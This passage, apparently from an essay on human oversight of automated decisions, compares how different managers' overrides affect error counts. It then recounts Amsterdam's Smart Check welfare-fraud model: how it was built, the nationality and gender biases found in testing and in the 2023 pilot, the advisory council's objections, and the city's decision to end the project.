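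| | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Manager who studies every file and often disagrees | 59 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Manager who corrects only obvious mistakes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The second manager is informed, independent and active, and would probably satisfy a court, but almost triples the number of errors. The third manager improves the decisions but agrees with the model 99.5% of the time, which could look like rubber-stamping. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know which overrides were right.

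### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Court cases start only when somebody suffers harm, discovers the cause and complains. Uber's drivers noticed at once that they could not work, but a borrower may never learn that a clerk glanced at a score for three seconds before refusing a loan. If a credit manager finds another firm's bankruptcy in an applicant's file and removes it, there is no court ruling or news report. Successful oversight is therefore largely missing from this kind of evidence.

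Amsterdam tried to find the faults in its Smart Check system before adopting it and later let journalists examine what it had done, which is less common. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the case. The city wanted a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. Caseworkers were already making that choice, and officials hoped a model would be fairer and more accurate.

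The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, because people could understand how it worked. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

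Tests still showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Reading the curves would not have revealed this. For example, a curve might add risk for people who have moved house several times. It would treat everyone with the same number of moves alike, but if migrants move more often, it would add risk to a larger share of them. To find the bias, the city had to compare the model's mistakes across groups, using the nationality data it had kept out of the model.

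The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the measured bias. But when the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. This was possibly because the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, whom caseworkers had not picked at random. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

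Before the pilot, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members objected because they feared discrimination and questioned whether the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help. The city could test and adjust the model to address the fear of discrimination, but changing any of the 15 inputs could not resolve the objection to using it at all. The council could only advise, and the pilot went ahead.

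Inspection helped Amsterdam find one bias before the model had screened any applicants and another during a limited trial, and gave the city good enough evidence to stop. But most of that evidence came from counting the model's mistakes, which the city could also have done with a black-box model. The readable curves let officials see and choose which factors the model used, but they did not make its predictions accurate and could not show how it would treat the next group of applicants.
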